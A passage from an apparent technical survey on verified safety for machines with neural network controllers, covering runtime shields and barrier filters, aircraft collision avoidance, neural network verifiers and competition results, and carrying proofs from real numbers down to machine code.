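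Shields are particularly useful in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from a numerical reward, because without one a car would have to crash to learn to avoid crashes. Fulton and Platzer present a version called justified speculative control in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*. At each step, a monitor checks whether the last movement fitted the verified model. If it did, the learner may choose only actions that the ModelPlex check allows; otherwise, it may choose any action. They proved that if the movements always fit the model, the learner never enters an unsafe state during or after training. The proof assumes that the learner can observe the full state of the machine.

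Fulton and Platzer argue for lifting the restrictions when the model turns out to be wrong, because a wrong model can't justify its own list of safe actions and the best way out may be an action it forbids. For example, a model that includes only an obstacle ahead might forbid accelerating when a lorry is about to hit the car from behind. But the learner may also do something far worse than braking, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either choice. To steer the learner back, they reward it for reducing the difference between the model's predictions and the sensor measurements. This reduced the number of unsafe states in experiments with a simple model of adaptive cruise control, though they call the results preliminary.

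The later *Safe AI for CPS* proposes a more cautious way to handle uncertainty about the model. The system starts with several verified models, such as one for a dry road and one for ice, and discards those that its observations contradict. Until only one is left, it takes only actions that pass the checks of all the remaining models. This protects the car while it finds out which kind of road it is on, if one of the models is right, though it may make the car very slow at first.

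Some shields guard an unverified neural controller with a barrier function that is itself an unverified neural network. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) points out that without formal verification of the barrier network, there is no guarantee that it is correct.

### Barrier function filters

A filter changes an unsafe action as little as possible instead of replacing it. It uses a control barrier function h, which by the usual convention is positive in safe states, the opposite of the barrier certificates described earlier. The filter lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

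rate of change of h ≥ −γh

The positive constant γ determines how early the filter acts. For the corridor robot, let h be the distance d to the obstacle. Its rate of change is −v, so the rule becomes v ≤ γd. If γ is 1 per second and the robot is 10 centimetres from the obstacle, it may drive at up to 10 centimetres per second. If the network proposes 25 centimetres per second, the filter sends 10. The robot might keep this speed for 0.22 seconds and cover 2.2 centimetres. At least 78 per cent of the distance therefore remains after each cycle, so the robot never reaches the obstacle.

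The sandbox would let this robot drive at full speed until it was 5.5 centimetres from the obstacle and then stop it abruptly. The filter slows the robot more gently, but starts at 25 centimetres. A larger γ makes the filter act later, but if γ exceeds 1/ε, about 4.5, the robot could hit the obstacle within one cycle.

A real machine has several controls, and the filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle to find the closest permitted action. This is fast if the controls enter the equations of motion linearly. Otherwise, according to Jäger and colleagues, it is difficult to guarantee an answer in time. There may also be no permitted action, for example when a car has to brake for the vehicle ahead but must not brake because of the one behind. Jäger and colleagues consider it an open problem to construct a valid barrier function for a nonlinear machine with limited actuators.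 They also describe "chattering", in which tiny changes near the boundary switch the constraint on and off, so that the commands jump back and forth and wear out the actuators.

Blending the two controllers' commands avoids the jumps. The safe controller gets more weight as the machine approaches danger. But two sensible commands may not make a sensible blend. If one controller steers left around a pillar and the other steers right, the average of their commands sends the machine straight into it. Jäger and colleagues therefore consider blending hard to certify.

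All of these guards treat the learned controller as a black box. They differ in what engineers need to know about the plant:

| Guard | Response to an unsafe action | Knowledge of the plant it needs |
|---|---|---|
| VeriPhy sandbox | Uses the fallback action | A verified model with an invariant, and a limit on the time between decisions |
| Simplex | Switches to the safe controller | The states from which the safe controller can recover |
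| Justified speculative control | Chooses another permitted action | A verified model, and measurements of the full state |
| Barrier function filter | Uses the closest permitted action | Equations for the effect of each control, and a barrier function that respects the actuators' limits |
| Reachability at runtime | Switches to the fallback controller | Equations accurate enough to predict the next few moments, and time to solve them |

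### A highway test

Prebet and colleagues compared a monitor with a shield on a simulated highway. Their network could brake, hold its speed or accelerate. It had learned to drive behind cars that rarely braked hard. They then had the front car make an emergency stop and gave the network's car only the weakest brakes its specification allowed. Every run began in a state where the proof showed a crash could be avoided.

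On its own, the network crashed in 99.6 per cent of 1,000 runs and earned an average reward of 5.44. With either the monitor or the shield, it never crashed, and its average reward rose to 16.47. In ordinary traffic, the shielded network earned as much as the best of the three versions, so the shield did not measurably reduce its reward. The car also drove differently under the two safeguards, holding its speed in 6.3 per cent of time steps with the shield and never with the monitor.

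The simulator departed from the verified model so often that a strict plant check would have switched the shield off almost everywhere. Prebet and colleagues instead used a weaker check that tested only whether the current state was inside the invariant. They also had to relax the speed limits in that check, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to the simulated cars, though the absence of crashes is still strong test evidence. A shield on a real road could face the same choice between a strict plant check that is rarely satisfied and a looser one that gives a weaker guarantee.

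### Aircraft have no safe stop

The robot and the car have an obvious fallback, which is to stop. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, and its pilot may take several seconds to follow an instruction. The airliner's fallback has to be a manoeuvre that stays safe for as long as the aircraft keeps flying.

Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues, in *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, used the proofs about ACAS X to build a controller of this kind. The controller has a library of seven plans, each made up of one or two advisories. For example, one plan advises "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more", then "descend at 2,500 feet per minute or more". The last advisory in a plan stays in effect indefinitely, so a proof about the plan covers unlimited time.

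Every second, the controller checks whether at least one plan would still be safe after one more second in which the aircraft moves in any way the model permits. If so, it doesn't interfere. If not, but a plan is safe now, it starts that plan. It therefore acts at the last moment at which the proof still guarantees safety. To allow for the pilot's delay, each plan begins with up to five seconds in which the pilot may accelerate freely up or down. This widens the range of possible positions, so the controller has to act sooner.

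If no plan is provably safe, perhaps because a faulty reading hid the danger until too late, the controller chooses the plan with the largest guaranteed vertical separation. When an assumption fails, this is more useful than only raising an alarm, although the guaranteed separation may be too small to prevent a near collision.

Kouskoulas and colleagues tested the controller in simulation with the 2016 version of ACAS X. They selected encounters in which safe advice existed but ACAS X gave advice that could lead a pilot who followed it into a near collision. When the sensor noise stayed within the proof's assumptions, the controller prevented every near collision. They then used the noise from the actual tracking software, which broke those assumptions. In one encounter, the estimated horizontal distance jumped from 50 to 800 feet when the aircraft were dangerously close. Near collisions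 occurred in about 90 per cent of these encounters with ACAS X alone and about 45 per cent with the controller added.

In that combination, the controller only adjusted the scores that ACAS X gives to each advisory, so ACAS X could still overrule it. The controller did better alone. The halving also applies only to encounters chosen for their danger. In 500,000 encounters modelled on ordinary US air traffic, the controller reduced the probability of a near collision by 3.6 per cent, from 1.69 to 1.63 in 10,000. That difference is little more than twice the reported uncertainty in each figure. The dangerous situations are so rare in such a sample that they barely affect the average, which is a good reason to look for them by proof.

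The later a guard intervenes, the less it disturbs the pilot or the network, but the less margin it leaves for anything the model omits. Waiting until the last safe moment doesn't reduce safety if the model is accurate, but with the real tracker it left some encounters that no plan could make safe.

The US Air Force has used a guard of this type, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, on F-16 fighters since 2014. The system repeatedly predicts the path of an automatic recovery, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up, and compares it with a stored terrain map. When the recovery would only just clear the ground, the system takes control, and it returns control once the danger has passed. The unverified controller is the pilot, who may have blacked out in a hard turn. The system has saved pilots' lives, but its developers relied on simulation and flight tests rather than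 a formal proof that the aircraft can never hit the ground.

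## Proving that a neural network controller meets its specification

The guards described so far leave the controller unverified and correct its mistakes while the machine runs. Engineers can sometimes do better by proving, before the machine starts, that the monitor would accept every action the network could propose, so the fallback controller never has to overrule the network. But the proof must account for the network's weights, which limits how large the network can be.

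### A network with two neurons

Most of the neural network controllers that engineers have verified are ReLU networks. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron is "on" when it outputs its total and "off" when it outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the whole network is a single linear formula. The network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that the graph of its output consists of flat pieces joined at their edges.

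The following network could drive the corridor robot. Its input is the distance d to the obstacle in centimetres, and its output is the speed v:

h₁ = max(0, d − 5.5)

h₂ = max(0, d − 30.5)

v = h₁ − h₂

The robot's control envelope requires v to be between 0 and 25, and to be exactly 0 when d is below 5.5. Suppose the corridor is 100 centimetres long. To prove that v stays between 0 and 25, a solver might start with interval bounds, computing each neuron's range separately. Since h₁ lies between 0 and 94.5 and h₂ between 0 and 69.5, this gives a range for v of −69.5 to 94.5. These bounds are correct but too wide to prove the requirement. They allow h₁ to be 94.5 while h₂ is 0, which can't happen because both depend on the same d.

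Linear bounds preserve this dependence by enclosing each neuron's graph between two straight lines. Over this corridor, h₁ is at most 0.945d, and h₂ is at least 0.945(d − 30.5). Subtracting cancels the d terms and gives v ≤ 28.8. A similar calculation gives v ≥ −3.8. These bounds are much closer, but they still don't prove the specification.

The solver now splits the problem into two cases, according to whether the second neuron is on:

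- If it is on, d is at least 30.5. The first neuron is then on too, so v = (d − 5.5) − (d − 30.5) = 25.
- If it is off, d is at most 30.5 and v equals h₁, which is between 0 and 25.

The bound holds in both cases, so it holds everywhere. The other requirement needs no split, because both neurons are off when d is below 5.5.

If training had produced 5 and 30 instead of 5.5 and 30.5, the solver would have found a counterexample, such as a speed of 0.2 at a distance of 5.2. The robot would be in no danger, since it would move less than a millimetre before its next decision. A counterexample shows that the network violates its specification, but not necessarily that the machine will crash. This network would satisfy a wider envelope that allows slow driving near the obstacle.

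The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A network with 270 neurons has about 10⁸¹ patterns of on and off. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast for all of them. In practice, many neurons stay on or off throughout the region being checked, so the solver never has to split them.

### Verifiers and the networks they handle

Marabou, α,β-CROWN and nnenum automate this kind of reasoning. Marabou writes the network and its specification as mostly linear constraints and splits the nonlinear ones into cases. α,β-CROWN computes linear bounds on a graphics processor. The α refers to adjustable slopes, like the 0.945 above, which the tool tunes to tighten the bounds. The β refers to a method for using the information from each split. nnenum passes sets of inputs through the network, layer by layer, and divides a set when a neuron is on for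 some of its members and off for others.

The main test of such tools is an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. α,β-CROWN won, solving 3,164, and Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it beat their group's older tool, nnenum, which came 11th. Marabou did not compete. Most tools made few errors or none, but nnenum gave 58 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

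One set of test problems concerns ACAS Xu, a relative of ACAS X that advises aircraft when to turn. The set has 45 networks of 300 neurons each, and ten properties that some or all of the networks should have. The first attempts to verify them took from seconds to days per property, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems within 116 seconds each. They proved that the property held in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that computes linear bounds but never splits a problem into cases, proved only 54, which gives some idea of how much splitting helps.

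The competition's networks vary enormously in size:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Most problems solved by one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control systems with learned safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 of 200 |
| Image classifier for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200 |
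| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

The image results don't show that engineers can verify a controller with 138 million parameters. In the image problems, the verifier checks whether the classification of one picture survives small changes to its pixels. Those changes cover a tiny region of inputs, so most neurons never switch. A controller's specification has to hold in every state the machine might be in, and many more neurons switch over such a large region. When the ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites a network into another that computes exactly the same outputs but has more neurons that switch, the same property becomes harder to prove.

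The ACAS Xu results also do not directly prove anything about collisions, because the verified properties relate a network's inputs to its outputs and do not include equations for the aircraft's motion.

### Deriving the specification from a control envelope

The rule for combining proofs needs a specification ψ of the network that is strong enough to make the whole machine safe. VerSAILLE, a method that Teuber and colleagues developed, takes ψ from a safety proof in differential dynamic logic:

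*In every state that satisfies the invariant, the network's output passes the monitor.*

The invariant comes from the proof of the control envelope, and ModelPlex derives the monitor from the same model. A neural network verifier then searches for a state where the invariant holds but the network's output fails the monitor. If no such state exists, the machine is safe for as long as it runs.

The argument is the same induction as for the sandbox, except that the verifier has shown in advance that every output passes the monitor. The verifier has to examine only one decision, even though the guarantee covers any number of them. For example, the two-neuron network's outputs pass the corridor robot's monitor at every distance from 0 to 100 centimetres, so by the corridor theorem the robot can never hit the obstacle.

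To state this as a theorem, Teuber and colleagues had to represent the network as a program in the logic. The program assigns arbitrary values to the outputs and continues only if the network would compute those values. The theorem requires only that such a program exists, so nobody has to put this enormous program through KeYmaera X. Such a program exists for nearly all common kinds of neuron, not just ReLU.

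The cruise-control example shows what such a specification looks like. Let p be the gap to the car in front, v the rate at which the gap is growing (negative when it is closing), B the maximum braking rate and T the time between decisions. The invariant is that the car still has room to stop closing the gap:

p > 0 and p ≥ v²/2B

The monitor always accepts full braking. It accepts another relative acceleration a if the car will still have enough room at the next decision:

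p + vT + aT²/2 > (v + aT)²/2B

Another condition rules out the gap closing completely and reopening between two decisions. In the model, the car in front drives at a constant speed, so this proof doesn't cover emergency stops by that car.

Networks are usually reliable only on the range of values they were trained on. VerSAILLE can limit the check to that range, which here means gaps of up to 100 and relative speeds of up to 200 in either direction. The theorem then applies to a drive only while the gap and relative speed stay within those limits.

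### Polynomial conditions

In 2024 most verifiers accepted only linear conditions, so they could not handle the squares in these formulas. Mosaic, which Teuber and colleagues developed alongside VerSAILLE, reduces a polynomial specification to linear problems in four steps.

1. It encloses each curved boundary between straight ones. If B is 100, for example, the invariant's boundary is p = v²/200. A crude approximation is that a gap of 12.5 is enough for closing speeds up to 50, and a gap of 50 for closing speeds up to 100. States that pass this test are certainly inside the invariant. Another approximation identifies states that are certainly outside, and the states in between remain undecided.
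2. It divides the input space into tiles that don't overlap, so that every linear condition on the inputs is either true throughout a tile or false throughout it.
3. For each tile, it collects all the forbidden outputs into one linear problem and passes this to an ordinary verifier.
4. If the verifier finds a counterexample, Mosaic checks it against the original polynomials, since it may be a false alarm caused by the straight boundaries.

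One of the collision-avoidance specifications below can generate up to 39 trillion combinations of conditions. Mosaic uses the tiles to reduce these to about 19,000 problems.

Solvers for polynomials are slow, but in the exact check of the fourth step, the solver's only variables are the network's inputs, however many neurons there are. Cruise control, for example, has just two inputs. The neurons add no variables because Mosaic checks one region at a time, and no neuron switches within a region, so the network is a single linear formula there. The exact check makes Mosaic complete, meaning that given enough time it either proves the specification or finds a real violation.

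General-purpose verifiers have since begun to handle nonlinear conditions too. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 problems in a nonlinear cruise-control benchmark, and two other tools solved 49. Mosaic can also list every region in which a network fails, which is useful for repairing the network.

### Cruise control and an airship

Teuber and colleagues implemented Mosaic in a tool called N³V, which uses nnenum as its underlying verifier. They used reinforcement learning to train two cruise-control networks, one with two 64-neuron layers and one with four, and ran the tool on a laptop processor. Each analysis took between 47 seconds and five minutes.

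The larger network was unsafe. It chose a forbidden action in about 3 per cent of its input space, and some of those choices led to crashes in simulation. Teuber and colleagues then trained it further, starting about 13 per cent of the practice drives in the regions where it had failed. After two rounds, N³V proved it safe everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 with a relative speed close to zero. An emergency-braking fallback can cover those cases.

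A third experiment shows that testing can miss potentially unsafe actions. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, it flew 30,000 steps without a crash, but N³V then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The simulator drew its gusts at random, and the gust sequences that would cause a crash were so unlikely that they never came up. A proof has to cover every sequence the model allows, however unlikely.

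### Vertical collision avoidance

The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified give pilots the same kind of climb and descend advice as the ACAS X table. There is one network for each previous advisory, and each has six layers of 45 neurons. Teuber and colleagues took the control envelope from Jeannin and colleagues' proof about ACAS X, so they did not need a new proof about how the aircraft move.

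The analysis covered intruders in level flight up to 8,000 feet above or below, with 6 to 40 seconds left before the aircraft came dangerously close horizontally.

| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 21 minutes | None |
| Do not descend | Safe | 17 minutes | None |
| Descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more | Unsafe | 5.5 hours | 49,428 |
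| Climb at 1,500 or more | Unsafe | 5.2 hours | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 or more | Unsafe | 4.1 hours | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 or more | Unsafe | 4.9 hours | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 or more | Unsafe | 3.7 hours | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 or more | Unsafe | 4.5 hours | 7,846 |

Listing every failure took most of the time for the unsafe networks. Finding the first counterexample took between two minutes and an hour and a half. As with the ACAS X table, some of the failures may be harmless, but others clearly aren't. In one encounter, the pilot is already following an instruction to climb when the network changes it to an instruction to descend. The aircraft have a near collision six seconds later.

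The set is therefore unsafe. The two safe networks can't be used on their own, because if the "do not climb" network orders a climb, another network makes the next decision, and that one is unsafe. The two positive results also don't cover the output "clear of conflict", which means that the pilot needs no advice. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, they found counterexamples for both of these networks as well.

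The proof for the "do not climb" network depended on Mosaic's exact check because, with straight-line approximations alone, the verifier kept reporting violations that weren't real.

### Comparison with reachability tools

Teuber and colleagues also tried four reachability tools, NNV, JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR, on the larger cruise-control network. They made the task much easier by choosing starting states that covered only 0.009 per cent of what N³V had verified.

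NNV took 711 seconds to prove that the car was safe for 0.1 seconds, a single control step. The other three tools gave no answer, although Teuber and colleagues tried up to 12 configurations of each. N³V took 124 seconds to verify the retrained network for all the starting states and for unlimited time.

They also tried to get an unlimited guarantee by using NNV to show that the car never leaves the invariant. NNV accepts only straight boundaries, so they had to leave out states near the invariant's curved edge, where the network is most likely to make a fatal mistake. With one choice of settings, NNV "verified" the original network, which they already knew to be unsafe.

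This comparison favours N³V in some ways. The reachability tools dated from 2022 and 2023 and have improved since. N³V's 124 seconds also exclude the work of proving the control envelope, a step the other tools don't need. A reachability tool may be quicker for a machine that has no known envelope and a task that lasts only a few seconds. But a faster computer would not extend a reachability result that covers 0.1 seconds to a whole journey.

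General-purpose solvers did no better when Teuber and colleagues gave six of them the whole cruise-control problem as one large formula. Each ran out of memory, exceeded the 12-hour limit or returned an inconclusive result.

### Drug dosing

In the cruise-control result, KeYmaera X checked the proof about the car and N³V checked the network, but people joined the two results on paper. Daggitt and colleagues built their Vehicle language to close gaps of this kind. Vehicle translates one specification for both Marabou and the theorem prover. It can also turn the specification into a loss function that measures how badly a network violates it, so that training can reduce the violation.

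They used all of this in their study of a device that gives patients the antibiotic vancomycin. In their model, the concentration of the drug at time t after a single dose D is

D × kₐ/(V(kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

where V is the patient's blood volume, and kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The concentration rises to a peak and then falls. The condition on the network is that the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose must not exceed the safe limit.

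The exponentials look beyond the reach of a linear verifier, but at the peak they are just fixed numbers. In the example that Daggitt and colleagues exported to Rocq, kₐ is 4.5, kₑ is 3.5, V is 10 and the safe limit is 30. Each dose then peaks after about 0.25 units of time, at 0.0415 times its size. If c is the current concentration, the condition becomes

c + 0.0415D ≤ 30

For example, if the concentration is 20, the network may set a dose of up to about 241. The figure 0.0415 approximates an irrational number, so Vehicle uses fractions rounded slightly in the safe direction, and the Rocq proof checks that the rounding is safe.

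Marabou verified this condition for the network, which has 192 hidden neurons, and the Rocq proof shows that the condition is sufficient. Suppose the concentration has been safe until now and another dose is due. Doses are far enough apart that all the earlier ones have passed their peaks, so what remains of them can only decrease. The new dose adds at most its own peak, so the total stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies.

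Much of the proof is ordinary calculus, such as finding where a derivative is zero. Daggitt and colleagues could do it in Rocq because Rocq already had libraries for derivatives and limits. Agda has no such libraries, and Imandra would need new ones.

The result is narrower than a proof that the device is safe. It covers adults aged 18 to 89 who weigh between 50 and 100 kilograms, and it relies on the single-volume model of the body, although more detailed ones exist. It rules out only overdoses, so a network that always gave a dose of zero would satisfy the specification but leave the infection untreated. Daggitt and colleagues trained their network on simulated data, mainly to show that a network could meet the specification.

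### Learned invariants

In the cruise-control and drug-dosing studies, someone had to supply a proof about the physical system being controlled. The alternative is a learned certificate, such as a neural barrier function. Two of the 2026 competition's benchmarks test whether verifiers can check such a certificate.

In the first, called cersyve, each problem combines a controller, a model of the plant and a learned certificate into one large network. The certificate marks some states as safe. The verifier has to show that no marked state breaks the safety rules and that the plant never moves from a marked state to an unmarked one. Together, these two properties give an infinite-horizon guarantee. The leading tools solved all 12 problems, proving six certificates correct and finding errors in the other six.

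The second benchmark uses a learned Lyapunov function to test whether a controller returns a simplified quadcopter to a stable state. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems, while no other tool solved more than nine. The benchmark represents the quadcopter with another neural network, trained to imitate the quadcopter's equations. The proof therefore applies to that network, and we can't draw conclusions about the quadcopter from it without bounding the difference between the two.

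### Retraining

Engineers often retrain a network when they have new data. Any change to the weights invalidates the old proof about the network, but the proof about the machine remains valid. For cruise control, engineers then have to rerun N³V, which takes minutes. For the collision-avoidance networks, repeating the verification takes between 17 minutes and five and a half hours per network. For the drug pump, they have to rerun Marabou, but the Rocq proof does not change.

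Many changes to the physical system require only a new check of the network, not a new proof. The cruise-control theorem holds for any braking rate and any time between decisions, so engineers who fit new brakes only have to check the network again. The Rocq proof holds for any positive absorption and elimination rates that differ from each other, so a patient with unusual rates requires only another run of Marabou with those values, though the network may fail it. But if engineers want to allow for the car in front braking, they need a new envelope and a new proof.

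Someone also has to remember to repeat the check whenever the network changes. Vehicle can detect such a change in Agda, but its Isabelle version could not yet do so in 2026.

A new check can fail. Retraining can break a property that the old network had, and no method guarantees that further training will restore it. Each failed check does at least produce counterexamples for the next round.

### Scaling limits

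The collision-avoidance networks have 270 neurons, which in 2024 was close to the largest size for which anyone could prove properties that must hold over a network's whole input space. Teuber and colleagues cite other work on such properties that handled networks of about 100 neurons, and unlimited-time proofs by other methods that handled about 30. Verifiers have become much faster since then, as the competition shows, but the problems for its largest networks still involve small changes to single images.

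In the worst case, Mosaic's running time doubles with each additional neuron, but the time its exact check takes can grow far more steeply with each additional input. Mosaic therefore suits controllers that receive a few measured quantities, such as a gap and a speed, but not a network that steers directly from a camera image with thousands of pixels.

Engineers can make verification easier by training networks to have tight bounds. This usually makes the networks somewhat less accurate, and verifying them can still be difficult. One of the competition's benchmarks uses six image classifiers trained in this way. Before the competition, the benchmark's author ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and about 5 per cent remained undecided. The competition included 60 properties chosen to cover a range of difficulty, and no tool solved more than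 38.

Some newer robots and vehicles use foundation models, such as large language models that also interpret images. Zheng and colleagues consider direct verification of these models severely limited because the models are so large and most of what they do has no precise specification. A runtime guard is still an option.

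## Carrying the proof from real numbers to running code

The proofs described so far use real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. A processor stores each number in a fixed number of bits, usually 32 or 64, and rounds any number that doesn't fit. A theorem proved about the equations may therefore not hold for the running code.

Most programs use floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation with a limited number of digits. The common 64-bit format keeps 53 significant bits, or about 16 decimal digits. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰. Working from left to right gives 0, because 10²⁰ + 2020 has too many digits and rounds back to 10²⁰. Cancelling the two 10²⁰ terms first gives 2020.

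Controllers rarely handle numbers that large, but even a tiny rounding error can matter if the proof leaves no margin for it. The crosswind car stays on the road if the network's output is within 1.25 of the ideal correction. If the exact network deviates by up to 1.249999 and rounding adds another 0.00001, the theorem no longer applies. Engineers usually solve this by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need. They could verify a limit of 1.24 for the exact network, then show that rounding changes its output by less than 0.01.

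### From real numbers to intervals

For a runtime monitor, engineers can carry the proof all the way down to the processor's instructions. VeriPhy, the tool chain with which Bohrer and colleagues generated the corridor robot's sandbox, does this in stages:

| Form of the sandbox | Numbers | Where the proof takes place |
|---|---|---|
| Program in differential dynamic logic | Real numbers | KeYmaera X |
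| The same program, reinterpreted | Intervals of 32-bit integers | Isabelle |
| Program in the language CakeML | Intervals of 32-bit integers | HOL4 |
| Machine code for ARM or x64 processors | Intervals of 32-bit integers | HOL4, through CakeML's verified compiler |

A theorem connects each form to the one above it by showing that the higher-level program allows everything the lower-level program does. The safety result for the higher-level program therefore also holds for the lower-level one.

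The interval version represents each real number by two 32-bit integers, a lower bound and an upper bound. To add two intervals, the program adds the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately. If a sum is too large for 32 bits, the program replaces it with a special value that means "at least this large", instead of letting it wrap round to a negative number, as could happen in the speed limiter.

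Integers are precise enough here because the robot measures time in milliseconds and speed in millimetres per second, so distances come out in micrometres. The threshold εV, the distance the robot can cover before its next decision, is 220 × 250 = 55,000 micrometres, or 5.5 centimetres. The robot's starting distance of 75 centimetres, or 750,000 micrometres, needs only 20 bits.

Comparing two intervals has three possible results. Suppose that the distance sensor is accurate to within 2,000 micrometres, and the monitor has to decide whether the distance d is at least 55,000:

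| Sensor reading | Interval for d | Is d ≥ 55,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 58,000 | 56,000 to 60,000 | True |
| 52,000 | 50,000 to 54,000 | False |
| 55,000 | 53,000 to 57,000 | Unknown |

Suppose that the reading is 55,000 and the network proposes a speed of 200 millimetres per second. The monitor accepts a new speed if d is at least εV and the speed is within its limits, or if the speed is zero. Here, whether d is at least εV is unknown and the speed is within its limits, so the first condition is "unknown and true", which is unknown. The speed isn't zero, so the whole check is "unknown or false", which is also unknown. The sandbox treats an unknown result as a failed check and stops the robot. If the network had proposed a speed of zero, the check would have been "unknown or true", which is true, so a proposal to stop passes however uncertain the distance is.

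Bohrer and colleagues proved that when the interval version returns "true" or "false", the real-number version returns the same result. Their proof doesn't cover "unknown", so treating it as a failure may cause an unnecessary stop but can't let an unsafe action through. The plant monitor, which checks whether the world behaved as modelled, also treats "unknown" as a violation.

This example uses intervals to account for sensor error, but the robot's program treats each reading as exact and starts from an interval containing only that number. It could in principle use wider intervals.

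### From intervals to machine code

VeriPhy needs several provers because none of them covers the whole problem. KeYmaera X supports proofs about differential equations but not about processors. HOL4 has a verified compiler but no theory of hybrid systems, and Isabelle connects the two.

Moving a theorem from one prover to another could introduce errors. Bohrer and colleagues therefore made KeYmaera X write out every step of its proof, and proved in Isabelle that a small checking program accepts only valid proofs. The sandbox proofs are about 200,000 steps long. Isabelle itself would have needed days to check them, so they used CakeML to compile the checker into a program that checked the robot's proof in 6.5 seconds.

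The CakeML sandbox interacts with the outside world through six functions that the robot's builders supply. These fetch the constants, read the sensors, get a decision from the network, send a command to the motors, check whether to stop the program, and report a violation. About 150 lines of logic describe what the functions should do, but nobody proves that the builders' code does it. For example, the sensing function is supposed to return the true distance and time.

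CakeML programs also periodically clear memory they no longer use, and a long pause at the wrong moment could delay a decision beyond ε. The sandbox clears its memory after every cycle, which makes its timing more predictable. If a cycle still takes too long, the plant monitor reports a violation.

### The end-to-end theorem

The final theorem is that when the machine code has run and stopped normally, the robot's real state is safe. It has many conditions:

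- The dL model has a safety proof, and the robot starts in a state that satisfies its precondition.
- Sensing is sound, which means that the true distance and time lie within the intervals the program uses.
- The six outside functions behave as described.
- The plant monitor hasn't reported a violation.
- The program doesn't run out of memory, and someone eventually stops it.
- The unverified controller can't write to the sandbox's memory.
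- The outside solver was right about the arithmetic that KeYmaera X passed to it.
- CakeML's model of the processor is accurate.
- The cores of Isabelle and HOL4, about 12,000 lines of code, are correct, as are the hand translation of definitions between them and the program that reads in the proofs.

The guarantee is infinite-horizon even though it requires that someone eventually stops the program, because there is no limit on when that happens. The theorem holds whether the robot stops after ten cycles or ten million.

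Memory isolation is one of the easier conditions to meet, because a verified kernel such as seL4 can enforce it. The arithmetic is harder, because in 2018 the solvers that produced checkable proofs were too slow for problems of this size. Sound sensing can't be established by mathematics alone, and the trial on a real robot shows how much depends on it.

### The robot trial

Bohrer and colleagues tested the sandbox on a GoPiGo3, a small robot built around a Raspberry Pi computer, with a laser distance sensor. The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove straight towards it at 10, 15, 20 or 25 centimetres per second. Each control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, most of it spent communicating with the sensor.

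The robot ran with two controllers, one correct and one faulty. The correct one drove at the chosen speed and stopped when the model required it, so the monitor never intervened. The faulty one jumped to full speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it. The takeover came below the 5.5-centimetre threshold, presumably because the sandbox checks only once per cycle and the robot can travel about 5 centimetres in one cycle.

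In tests with a moving obstacle, the robot followed when the obstacle moved away. When the obstacle approached, the robot stopped before reaching it. In simulations, the plant monitor tolerated small sensor disturbances but raised an alarm when the disturbances were dangerously large or an obstacle moved maliciously.

The theorem assumes sound sensing, but the sensor detected only about 94 per cent of obstacles. If that figure applies to each reading independently, a robot that takes 14 readings on its way to the threshold has a 42 per cent chance of detecting the obstacle every time. Most misses would be harmless, because the robot has plenty of room and takes another reading a fifth of a second later. But a miss just before the threshold could cause a crash. The plant monitor might not help, because a missed obstacle probably looks like a long clear corridor, and the monitor accepts any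 distance that is large enough.

Even successful readings could be off by 3 centimetres in either direction. The robot stopped with a sensible margin of about that size, but the program's proof still treats each reading as exact. The trial is good evidence that the sandbox is fast enough and not too cautious, but it can't establish that the theorem's assumptions were true.

### A game against small errors

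VeriPhy's proof covers the code around a network. The network's rounding errors don't matter because the monitor checks every output. VerSAILLE instead verifies the network directly, without a monitor. Its theorem applies to a network that calculates with real numbers, so rounding errors in the running network matter.

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, extend VerSAILLE to errors in sensing, computation and actuation. They describe safety as a game between two players. Demon chooses the control actions and tries to keep the machine safe, while Angel chooses the errors and tries to cause an accident. Each round has four steps:

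1. Angel may change the sensor readings by up to a fixed amount.
2. Demon chooses an action from the control envelope.
3. Angel may change that action by up to a fixed amount, δ.
4. The machine moves, and Angel decides when the next round begins, within the usual time limit.

An envelope is robust if Demon can keep the machine safe forever, whatever Angel does. Some envelopes that are provably safe in exact arithmetic are not robust.

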